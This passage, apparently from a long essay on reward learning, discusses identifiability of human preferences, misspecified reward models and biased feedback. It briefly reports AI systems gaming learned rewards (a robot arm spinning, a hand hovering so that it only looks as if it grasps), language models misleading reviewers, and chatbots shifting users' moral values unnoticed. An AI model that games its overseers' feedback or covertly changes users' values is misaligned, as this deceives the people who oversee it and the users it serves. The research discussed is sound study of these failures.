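People may also not notice when a system influences them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compares people's moral ratings at three points across a "strict change", a "lenient change" and a control condition. It reports that short chatbot conversations shifted moral judgements in the intended direction, that the shifts lasted 14 days, and that users might not be aware of the influence. It also cites an earlier experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes despite explicit warnings about the bias. A variable such as "the user knew the system might influence them"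 could therefore equal 1 for someone whose values the system had changed without their noticing.

### Giving the learner a written account

So far the designer has had to choose the variables. A reward model built from a language model takes text as input, so the designer could instead supply a written account of Bob's or Diana's circumstances and rely on the model to identify the relevant facts. This would be much more flexible, but it would work only if the model's scores change when a relevant fact changes.

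Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *EVALUESTEER*. They built 288 profiles of imaginary users, each combining values from World Values Survey answers with style preferences, such as for warm or concise replies. They then gave six models pairs of replies and asked which one each user would prefer. With no profile, the best model chose correctly 42% of the time (guessing would score 50%). With the full profile of about 200 value statements, it reached about 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%.

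The last figure overstates how well the models do, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which a strong model chose perfectly when given just the relevant statements. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and several are small. Still, the full profile contained everything the models needed, and they often failed to pick out the part that applied. They also tended to follow style when it conflicted with values. A designer who keeps adding facts to a written account may make the relevant ones harder for a model to pick out.

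Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a stranger failure in reward models that take as input a user's past comparisons, with each reply marked as chosen or rejected. They swapped the marks but left the text of the replies alone, which turned each user into one with exactly the opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the history, since including it raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

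A perfect model should reverse far more than one in seven predictions, though not all of them, since some replies are better for almost anyone. Wang and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt didn't help. Their method, which uses the past choices to adjust some of the model's weights, improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best alternatives.

Sometimes the input needs a different kind of information rather than more text. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), small models given only people's choices failed to adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences, but adapted when also given how long each person took to choose. That result comes from simulated preferences and a model with 124 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about what a large model could do.

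None of these experiments addressed what a system *ought* to do. The correct answer was always the reply the user preferred, whereas for Bob and Diana the question is which of the person's preferences should count. A capable language model given both stories in full would probably agree with most readers that Bob should be left alone and Diana encouraged a little. That would be a practical advance over a table of four numbers. But the model's rule would have come from outside Bob's and Diana's ratings, most likely from the human writing and feedback in its training. A designer who relied on the model would be trusting those writers and raters to have judged such cases well. Where they disagreed, the verdict would depend on whose judgements the training happened to favour.

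### When people know the facts and still disagree

Suppose two sensible people know every fact about Diana that anyone can think of and still disagree about whether the trainer should nudge her. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) connects such disputes to the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if you remove one grain at a time. The paper distinguishes three philosophical answers, and each implies something different about whether more information would help.

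On one view, nothing in the world settles where to draw the line, so even if we knew everything about the universe, we would have no grounds for choosing one grain over the next. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to value pluralism, according to which no single scheme can rank all human values. Diana's evening of peace and her workout, for example, may be good in ways that have no common measure. If so, more facts could clarify what she stands to gain and lose, but they couldn't show that one option was better. Supervenience could still hold, because the full description would determine that neither option is better than the other. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with refusal, a form of feedback in which people reject a system's specification as unsuitable. They leave open whether refusal by itself can lead to anything better.

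A second view locates the vagueness in our words. Two communities can agree on different definitions of a heap without either being wrong about the sand. The dispute about Diana may likewise turn on whether "manipulation" covers a nudge that she asked for last month and doesn't want tonight. If so, more facts about Diana won't help. We would need to know how the people concerned use the word, or they would need to decide. Each way of settling the term would then give a different rule for getting from a full description to a verdict. Dobbe and colleagues complain that in practice this view leaves the decision to designers or to the people affected, without guidance on how to make it. One of their examples is the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI, which left the precise technical solutions to standards or to the provider's discretion.

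According to the third view, there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, and we just don't know it. There would then be a fact about whether the trainer should nudge Diana, and more information could help reveal it, so adding variables makes the most sense on this view. The view fits what Dobbe and colleagues call normative uncertainty, in which the system has yet to learn some feature of its environment. They contrast this with normative indeterminacy, in which the standards don't exist yet. Modelling indeterminacy as uncertainty would mean searching the data for an answer that nobody has given.

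Dobbe and colleagues pair this third view with learning reward functions from behaviour. Someone can believe that moral questions have exact answers and still doubt that behaviour reveals them, but the pairing does describe a common research programme. They quote Stuart Russell's principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. They object that behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, because people give few signals or because collecting more would require surveillance or manipulation.

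## Can what people want be worked out from the feedback they give?

Dobbe and colleagues objected that people give too few signals of what they want. Suppose instead that a learner could watch Alice for as long as it needed, without disturbing her, until it could predict exactly what she would do in every situation. Even then, it may not be able to work out her reward function. In the argument about Bob and Diana, each self's scores were given, so if perfect observation can't supply them, designers are worse off than that argument implies.

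To begin with, let us also give the learner a correct model of how Alice's rewards lead to her choices.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with the right model, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as two did in the thermostat example. Skalse (2025) calls this partial identifiability in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. More data of the same kind doesn't show which reward function is right, because the competing ones all fit it equally well.

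Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward function, called *potential shaping*, that never changes which policies are best. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and set

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The new reward function adds a credit for entering a state and subtracts it afterwards.

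In *Montezuma's Revenge*, suppose $R_1$ gives 10 for taking the key and 0 for everything else. Let $\Phi$ be 4 at the top of the ladder and 0 elsewhere, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. Under $R_2$, climbing to the top earns 3.6, taking the key from there earns 6, and each step spent standing at the top earns −0.4. A player who climbs and then takes the key earns 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 under $R_2$ and 0.9 × 10 = 9 under $R_1$. A player who climbs and stays at the top forever earns 0 under both, because the later penalties under $R_2$ add up to 3.6 after discounting.

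For any choice of $\Phi$, the same cancellation changes the total over an endless task by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically, whatever the transition probabilities. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same everywhere. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged.

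### When the odds change

Other changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same only under particular transition probabilities. Skalse defines one that he calls *$S'$-redistribution*. Two reward functions differ in this way if every action has the same expected reward under both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R_1(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right]$$

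Suppose Alice's assistant can order a sandwich or a "surprise" dish, which is curry or soup with equal chance. The sandwich is worth 1 to her. She might love curry and get nothing from soup, or the other way round:

| | Curry | Soup | Surprise at 50–50 | Surprise at 90–10 | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she loves curry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| If she loves soup | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

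At even odds, the surprise is worth 1 to Alice whether she loves curry or soup, so she is indifferent between it and the sandwich. Watching her order for ten years wouldn't reveal which dish she loves. Then the restaurant changes its kitchen and sends curry nine times out of ten. The assistant should now order the surprise if she loves curry and the sandwich if she loves soup, but it can't tell from her past orders which she loves.

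Any other pair of rewards that adds up to 2 also fits Alice's behaviour, including 1,001 for curry and −999 for soup. So if the assistant picks the wrong pair, there is no limit to how much it could lose by Alice's own standards. It could choose cautiously among the pairs that fit to cope with this uncertainty, but it still wouldn't know her tastes.

Skalse analyses the three models of choice that researchers use most. One assumes that people always choose the best action. The other two are noisy models, which assume that people choose better actions more often, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. The noisy models leave less ambiguity about the reward function, because how often someone picks the worse option indicates how much worse it is, whereas the choices of someone who never errs show only which option is better. This remaining ambiguity does little harm if the transition probabilities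 and the discount factor stay the same. But he finds that if either changes, the ambiguity under all three models can be too large to guarantee good behaviour.

### Feedback that would settle it

The assistant could resolve its uncertainty by asking Alice to choose between curry and soup. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks curry 88% of the time if she loves curry and 12% of the time if she loves soup. It could also ask her to rate each dish when it arrives. Asking her again about the surprise and the sandwich would be useless while the odds stay even.

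Demonstrations help if they come from more than one environment. Suppose the assistant can also watch Alice order at a second restaurant, where the surprise is curry 90% of the time. If her choices are noisy in the way the model assumes, she orders the surprise there about 69% of the time if she loves curry and 31% if she loves soup. Her behaviour at the two restaurants gives two equations:

$$0.5x + 0.5y = 1, \qquad 0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8$$

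These have only one solution, $x = 2$ for curry and $y = 0$ for soup. A second person at the other restaurant would work just as well, provided they had the same tastes as Alice.

Skalse reports that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed more generally how combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity. He also proves what would follow if a learner knew every preference a person has between gambles over whole courses of events that begin in the same state. Any two reward functions that fit those preferences would differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling, so the same behaviour would be best under both, whatever the transition probabilities.

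So if the model of choice is right, partial identifiability comes largely from asking the wrong questions. This conclusion depends on the person's rewards staying the same from one environment to the next. If a month at the second restaurant gives Alice a taste for curry, the two equations describe different tastes, and solving them together gives neither her old tastes nor her new ones.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

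People are forgetful, impatient and inconsistent, and nobody has a correct model of how people's wants lead to their choices. The learner would therefore have to infer the model along with the reward. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone can't determine both.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and $p$ is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. They assume that the learner already knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, so more observation would not help. A pair is compatible with the evidence if $p(R) = \pi$.

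They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner makes the pair compatible. One such planner $p$ ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$ for any $R$.

Suppose Alice orders a burger every night. She may want burgers and act sensibly on that, or she may want to eat healthily but lack willpower. She may also want nothing and order burgers automatically, or hate burgers and always do the opposite of what she wants. With suitable planners, all four accounts predict every order she will ever place. Observing her at a second restaurant wouldn't show which account is right, because each planner can also specify what she would do there.

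Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the system follows, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss. For example, if a reward function's best policy scores 10, its worst scores −10, and the system's policy scores $v$, then the system's loss is $10 - v$, the gap between its score and the best one. If the true reward function is the opposite, the loss is $10 + v$. The two losses add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more.

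The theorem still applies if we ask Alice what she wants, because her answers are part of her behaviour. A planner can produce honest answers, polite ones or systematic lies. To treat her answers as a report of her reward function, we have to assume something about how the two are related.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the published version of the work, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that simplicity favours the wrong explanations. If they are right, a learner can't rule out the perverse Alice by preferring simpler theories, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, even though she seems a needlessly complicated hypothesis.

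They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair can be used to compute the person's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

- The reward is always 0, and the planner outputs the policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
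- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these adds only a few lines to a program for the policy. A sensible account of Alice has to contain much more, such as how strongly a burger tempts her when she is tired and which of her orders are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods. A full account of people's biases would have to specify why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra binary digit of program. If the sensible account were just 20 digits longer than an absurd one, it would start out about a million times less likely, and no observation could change that ratio, because both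 predict the same behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible account is longer, but they don't prove it. They support the conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. The length of an account also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the correct account of Alice is a single digit, so the two have to assume a "reasonable" language, which has no settled definition.

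Another part of their argument doesn't need the conjecture. Suppose we negate the reward function in the sensible account and change the planner so that it negates its input. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer. So in any language where a minus sign takes little code, we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Alice wants from its exact opposite.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

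People nevertheless constantly judge what other people want, and they often agree in these judgments. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. His behaviour is still compatible with any reward function, including one that rewards misspelling and blushing. But if we assume that expressions of shame and regret indicate that a person has failed to get what they wanted, we can infer that he was trying to spell the word correctly. Simplicity also becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that shame means much the same thing on most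 occasions than to interpret each blush separately.

In this sense, every reward learning method contains a normative assumption. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, rules out the perverse Alice, because she always picks the option with the lower reward. I doubt that many designers worry about excluding her. It is harder to choose between the Alice who wants burgers and the Alice who wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. Both are believable, and her friends might disagree about which is right.

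The assumption about regret would help if Alice groaned after every burger, but not if the assistant had soothed her into contentment. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that nobody would want a system that simply minimised shame or regret.

They also discuss cases in which a system overrides what a person wants, and their analysis applies to Bob. After he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he watches the videos eagerly. One explanation is that his reward function has changed and he is acting sensibly on the new one. Another is that his reward function hasn't changed, but the system has disrupted his ability to act on it. Both explanations fit everything he does before and after. We therefore can't tell from his behaviour alone whether Bob has two reward functions, as the DR-MDP represents him, or one that he no longer follows.

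A system that remains uncertain between these explanations may still choose to influence Bob if it maximises expected reward. With his ten-step totals (100 for leaving him alone, and −1,000 or 1,000 for influencing him throughout), it would influence him if it gave his new evaluation more than a 55% chance of being the one that counts. If natural Bob objected only mildly and scored the influenced run at 95, a 0.6% chance would be enough.

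### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

A designer who adopts a plausible model of how people choose may hope that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward. Skalse studies when this is true. He calls a model robust to a particular error if every reward function that fits the feedback under the assumed model is still equivalent, or close, to the true one.

He finds that the model that assumes people choose perfectly isn't robust to any error. The models that assume noisy choices tolerate several kinds of error, but even a slight mistake about the transition probabilities or the discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward function.

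In the surprise dish example, suppose the true odds are 50–50 and Alice is indifferent between the surprise and the sandwich, but the learner puts the chance of curry at 60%. Its rewards for curry ($x$) and soup ($y$) must then satisfy $0.6x + 0.4y = 1$. One solution is −19 for curry and 31 for soup. At the true odds, those rewards make the surprise worth 6 and the sandwich 1, when the two should be equal. More extreme solutions produce larger errors, and the data don't rule them out.

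A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake impatience for indifference. Suppose a burger tonight is worth 4 to Alice, and skipping it would, ten steps later, bring her a health benefit worth 10. If her discount factor is 0.9, the benefit is worth only $10 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 3.5$ to her tonight, so she orders the burger. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that she values the benefit at no more than $4 / 0.99^{10} \approx 4.4$, which is less than half its true value to her. Skalse points out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that behavioural studies suggest people discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially, as the standard formula does.

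He also proves that none of the standard models is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour. If someone prefers A to B by a reward difference of 0.01, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they choose A 50.25% of the time. If they prefer B by the same amount, it predicts 49.75%, so a tiny error in how often they are observed to choose A can reverse the inferred preference.

Skalse acknowledges that these results describe the worst case. The last one is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who is almost indifferent loses little if the system gets their preference backwards. But a person's choices can also look nearly random because they choose carelessly, and that person could lose more. Knowledge about which reward functions are plausible can also rule out bad solutions. Most people would immediately reject −19 for curry and 31 for soup. Skalse gives an example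 in which such a restriction makes any error about the discount factor harmless, though he calls the example rather contrived. He also reports that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in experiments that wrong models of choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. For a designer, these experiments are probably more informative about ordinary cases than the theorems are.

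### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A designer could try to get people to express preferences the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple delivery game. Players lose a point for most moves, gain a point for each coin and earn 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers taught all participants these rewards, then showed them pairs of short routes and asked which they preferred.

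They considered two main models of how people compare routes. The usual assumption is the *partial return* model, in which people add up the points earned along each route. In the *regret* model, people judge how far each route falls short of the best decisions available. A route that collects a coin but leads away from the goal may earn more points than another route and still have higher regret.

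When the researchers displayed the relevant number beside each route, people's choices moved towards the intended model, and the reward functions learned from those choices improved. This was a proof of concept, because displaying the number requires the designer to already know the true reward function. The researchers then trained people to use one of the models, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training made choices fit the intended model better, but the learned reward functions improved only for people trained on regret. For people trained on partial return, the learned reward functions were worse than without training.

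Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to identifiability problems in the partial return model. So people can answer exactly as a model assumes and still reveal too little about what they want, as Alice does when she orders at even odds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better reward functions, but their own results contradict this.

When people were trained in one game and tested in another, the learned reward functions improved under both models, although people trained on regret didn't follow that model any more closely than untrained people did. The researchers suspect that the training had tired them. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking which path reflected "better decision-making" didn't move them significantly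 towards regret. The learned reward functions improved with both questions.

The results suggest that designers can get better data by paying attention to how they ask. But the groups were small, and the researchers could check the answers because they had given everyone the same reward function. When we ask Alice about dinner, we have no known reward function to check her answers against. If training changes her answers, we can't easily tell whether she is expressing her wants more clearly or has learned to want something else. The same paper cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgements when they know their answers will train a system.

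### Is there a "true" reward function to aim for?

Carroll and colleagues consider whether a designer could avoid the problem of changing rewards by finding the person's "true" reward function, meaning what the person would want the system to pursue if all of their selves were taken into account. Even if such a function exists, learning it would require either correcting for everything that distorts people's feedback or getting undistorted feedback from them.

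To make the corrections, a learner would need a complete model of human bias. Carroll and colleagues regard the Bradley-Terry model as clearly wrong, and think it would be extremely hard to write down a better one that covered every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is an obstacle to learning the biases from data instead. Researchers have tried to learn biases and rewards together by making extra assumptions, but Carroll and colleagues judge this difficult even when the assumptions are favourable.

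The alternative is to put people in ideal conditions for judging. Philosophers have long used this idea to explain what makes something good. Firth (1952) proposed asking how an ideal observer who knew and perceived everything would react. Brandt (1959) asked for someone fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but "otherwise normal". Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to AI, proposing that a system should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody can be put in these conditions. Alice can't become omniscient before choosing her dinner, so we can't get the feedback she would give if she were.

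Their objection shows that a designer can't obtain the true reward function exactly, but an approximation might be good enough. Without being omniscient, we can tell Alice what her doctor said, ask her after lunch instead of when she is hungry, and give her a week to reconsider. Carroll and colleagues doubt that better approximations will eventually make the gap unimportant, because they see no convincing proposal for achieving this at scale. That is a judgement about the state of research in 2024, and it is much weaker than a proof.

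I think approximations do weaken their rejection when people would readily disown the errors. A weak chess player isn't trying to lose, and will say so. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline will often regret it within seconds. In such cases we have a fairly good idea of what the person was trying to do, so we can check whether a new learning method gets closer to it.

Diana's case is harder because both of her selves could know every fact about exercise and still disagree about whether the trainer should nudge her, since one of them has to get off the couch. Brandt's requirement of calm might count against a woman scrolling through bad news, but also against one exhilarated after a workout. We would already need a view about whose judgement to trust before we could say which self is closer to the ideal. If a new method reported that Diana "really" wants the nudge, we could not check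 it independently, whereas we can for the chess player.

Better conditions for judging also help Diana only with facts that somebody can give her, and some of what matters may be invisible to her, the trainer or both.

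## What happens when something that matters is invisible to the learner or the person?

Some gaps in a description involve no moral dispute. If a feeding robot's reward function leaves out spilled food, everyone agrees that the food should have counted. But the omission is hard to notice, because the learner may have no data about the food, or the person giving feedback may not have seen it fall.

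### Rewarding only part of what matters

Suppose Alice's assistant has two hours each evening to divide between her work ($a$ hours) and her health ($b$ hours). The value to her is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra hour on either adds less than the one before. An even split is best and gives 1 + 1 = 2. If the reward function includes only $a$, the assistant spends both hours on work, and the value falls to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

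The fall may not be visible at first. If the assistant starts with 0.2 hours on work and 1.8 on health, the real value is about 1.79. Moving time to work raises it to 2 at the even split, after which it falls. A designer who checked the results before then would see the reward and the real value rising together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and the designer's reward function covers only some of them. The paper proves that if the system keeps improving its reward until it settles in one state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to earn more reward.

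This outcome isn't always bad. If Alice valued health a tenth as much, so that the value was $\sqrt{a} + 0.1\sqrt{b}$, moving from the even split to all work would raise it from 1.1 to 1.41, close to the maximum of 1.42.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value $u$, the feasible states with value at least $u$ must form a compact set, which here means that no attribute can grow or fall without bound. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Alice's square roots fail this condition because $b$ can't go below 0. Suppose instead that $b$ can go negative, as with sleep debt, and that the value is $2 - e^{-a} - e^{-b}$, still with $a + b = 2$. An even split has a value of about 1.26. The value falls to about −18 at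 $a = 5$ and $b = -3$, and to about −2,979 at $a = 10$ and $b = -8$. If the value were simply $a + b$, the first condition would fail, and the same moves would leave the value at 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system optimizes for these two, total value rises, levels off and then falls. It is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. The sum of the two rewarded attributes is highest when each is about 7.07, which leaves nothing for the other two and brings total value down to about 14.1. The example doesn't quite meet the conditions for unlimited loss, although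 the paper presents it as doing so. A negative number has a positive square, so letting diversity go below zero frees no resources.

The theorems also assume that the attributes compete for the same resources and that the system optimises as far as it can. A designer can change the reward partway through. When Alice's assistant has reached 1.5 hours of work and 0.5 of health, another minute on health is worth about 1.7 times as much as another minute on work, so she could switch the reward to health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such switching can guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the reward. But the person has to see the current state, including the attributes that the reward omits. Their other remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, which they acknowledge is hard when those attributes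 are numerous and unknown.

### When a learned reward attaches to the wrong thing

When a reward function is learned, a designer might hope that people's choices would show which attributes matter. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. They used each task's known true reward function to generate 52,326 comparisons between stretches of behaviour. They then trained a neural network to predict the comparisons and trained a policy on the network's rewards. The network's inputs included everything the true reward depended on.

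| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning took the arm to speeds far beyond any in the data. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the examples. The network learned to reward a lower *signed* distance, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the mouth.

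Testing the network on new comparisons didn't expose these errors, because the new comparisons came from the same kinds of movement as the old ones. Policy training had worked. The learned reward function gave the spinning arm about 45 points and gave a policy trained on the true reward about 3, so the arm was doing what the network rewarded.

In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the inputs. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs still succeeded 99.0% of the time. So a robot can learn to feed a patient without observing the food if the reward comes from someone who does observe it. The learned reward failed because the comparisons depended on information about the food that was missing from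 its inputs.

Adding inputs doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the reaching task, performance improved as the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds. In the scratching task, the network failed even though it had all the relevant low-level measurements, and performance improved greatly only when the researchers added a feature recording whether the robot had scratched the itch. In both tasks, the designer had to know beforehand which facts mattered.

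These experiments used small networks from 2022 trained on simulated choices, so they show how the failure happens but not how often it happens in current systems. The problem also occurs outside reward learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so a system can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

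### When the learner is wrong about what the person knew

A learner can also observe the world accurately but lack facts about the person in it. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on inverse reinforcement learning with misspecified models, give the example of someone who travels to a café that has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed might conclude they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their password, the learner might conclude they enjoy resetting it. And if it wrongly thinks an action was available, it might infer that the person strongly dislikes that action.

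Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose a woman spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors elsewhere could bring it below 99%. If the designer picks the more accurate model, the system learns the wrong objective. Records of people's behaviour may make this worse, because a log of someone's online activity can contain months of reading course notes but omit the exam and internship the reading was for. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the way a person studies might show that they are working towards a goal, which would give the model that includes the goal an advantage, but they doubt this always happens in practice.

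They also simulated a student who had nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and left it until the last day. After six days of delay, a learner that assumed she chose well apart from random errors was very confident that she didn't care about the work. When she finally did it, the learner's estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started, because the learner could explain the delay followed by the work only as random errors. A second learner, which allowed that she might give too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, never became confident that she didn't care.

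### When the person sees only part of what happened

The person who judges a system's behaviour can be mistaken about it too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. Lang and Forré also cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers and programs.

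If the learner attributes this approval to what the hand actually did, it will reward hovering in front of the ball. It could do better with information about what the viewers believed. Lang and colleagues (2024), in earlier work summarised by Lang and Forré, represented a person's belief as a probability for each course of events that might have occurred. The feedback then reflects the average value of those possibilities.

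For example, suppose a viewer is 80% sure that the hand has grasped the ball and otherwise thinks it is in front. If grasping is worth $g$ to the viewer and hovering is worth $h$, the viewer's rating is

$$0.8g + 0.2h$$

Suppose a viewer is 80% sure that they are seeing a grasp rather than a hover. If they value grasping at 10 and hovering at 0, they give a rating of 8. But values of 5 for grasping and 20 for hovering also produce a rating of 8, and a system trained on those values would hover. The same arithmetic hid Alice's taste for curry, with the kitchen's odds in place of the viewer's uncertainty. A second camera angle can distinguish the two pairs of values. If it leaves the viewer only 30% sure of a grasp, the rating would be 3 under the first pair and 15.5 under the second. But to use this difference, the learner must know that the viewer was 80% sure from the first angle and 30%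 sure from the second.

### The vulnerability that the reviewer missed

Lang and Forré think it unrealistic that people form probabilities over entire courses of events. They suppose that people judge behaviour by a few *features*, such as how simple a program is. Each feature has an actual strength in the program, a strength the person believes it has, and a weight for how much the person likes it. The person's rating is the sum of each feature's believed strength times its weight, and the real value is the same sum calculated with the actual strengths.

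In their example, a reviewer rates blocks of code on four features. The strengths below are theirs, but the ratings use assumed reviewer weights of −10 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Block, as the reviewer sees it | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
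| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block D contains a vulnerability that the reviewer hasn't noticed. The four ratings are enough to work out the weights for syntax errors, simplicity and validity. But the weight for vulnerabilities is multiplied by zero in every row, so +10 fits the ratings as well as −10 does. Block D is worth −7 if the weight is −10 and 13 if it is +10, and a system trained with the +10 weight would put vulnerabilities into its code.

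In this example, the ambiguity remains even though the learner knows exactly what the reviewer believes about each block, but that knowledge still helps. A learner that assumed the reviewer had seen everything would combine block D's rating of 3 with its actual features and conclude that vulnerabilities have a weight of exactly 0. That conclusion would be wrong, yet consistent with all four ratings. A learner with the correct model of the reviewer's beliefs would find that the weight could be anything, so the designer would at least know what to ask about.

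Lang and Forré then add a fifth block with the same actual features as block D, but this time the reviewer notices the vulnerability. The rating is −10 + 3 = −7, so the weight on vulnerabilities must be −10, and the ambiguity disappears even though the reviewer still misses the vulnerability in block D. Without the model of the reviewer's beliefs, the learner would have two blocks with identical features but ratings of 3 and −7. A least-squares fit, the usual compromise, would give vulnerabilities a weight of −5, half as bad as the reviewer thinks they are.

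The general condition is as follows. Let $\mathcal{E}$ turn a set of weights into the ratings they would produce, let $\Lambda$ turn it into the real values of everything the system could do, and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain the sets of weights that the designer considers possible. The remaining ambiguity is

$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

Here $\ker \mathcal{E}$ contains every change to the weights that leaves all the ratings the same. The ambiguity vanishes if none of the changes in $\mathcal{V}$ affects any real value. One way to ensure this is to collect ratings until linear combinations of the features people *believe* they see can reproduce the actual features of anything the system might do. Background knowledge can also resolve the ambiguity. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, knowing beforehand that a child's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of her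 liking for moral lessons is enough.

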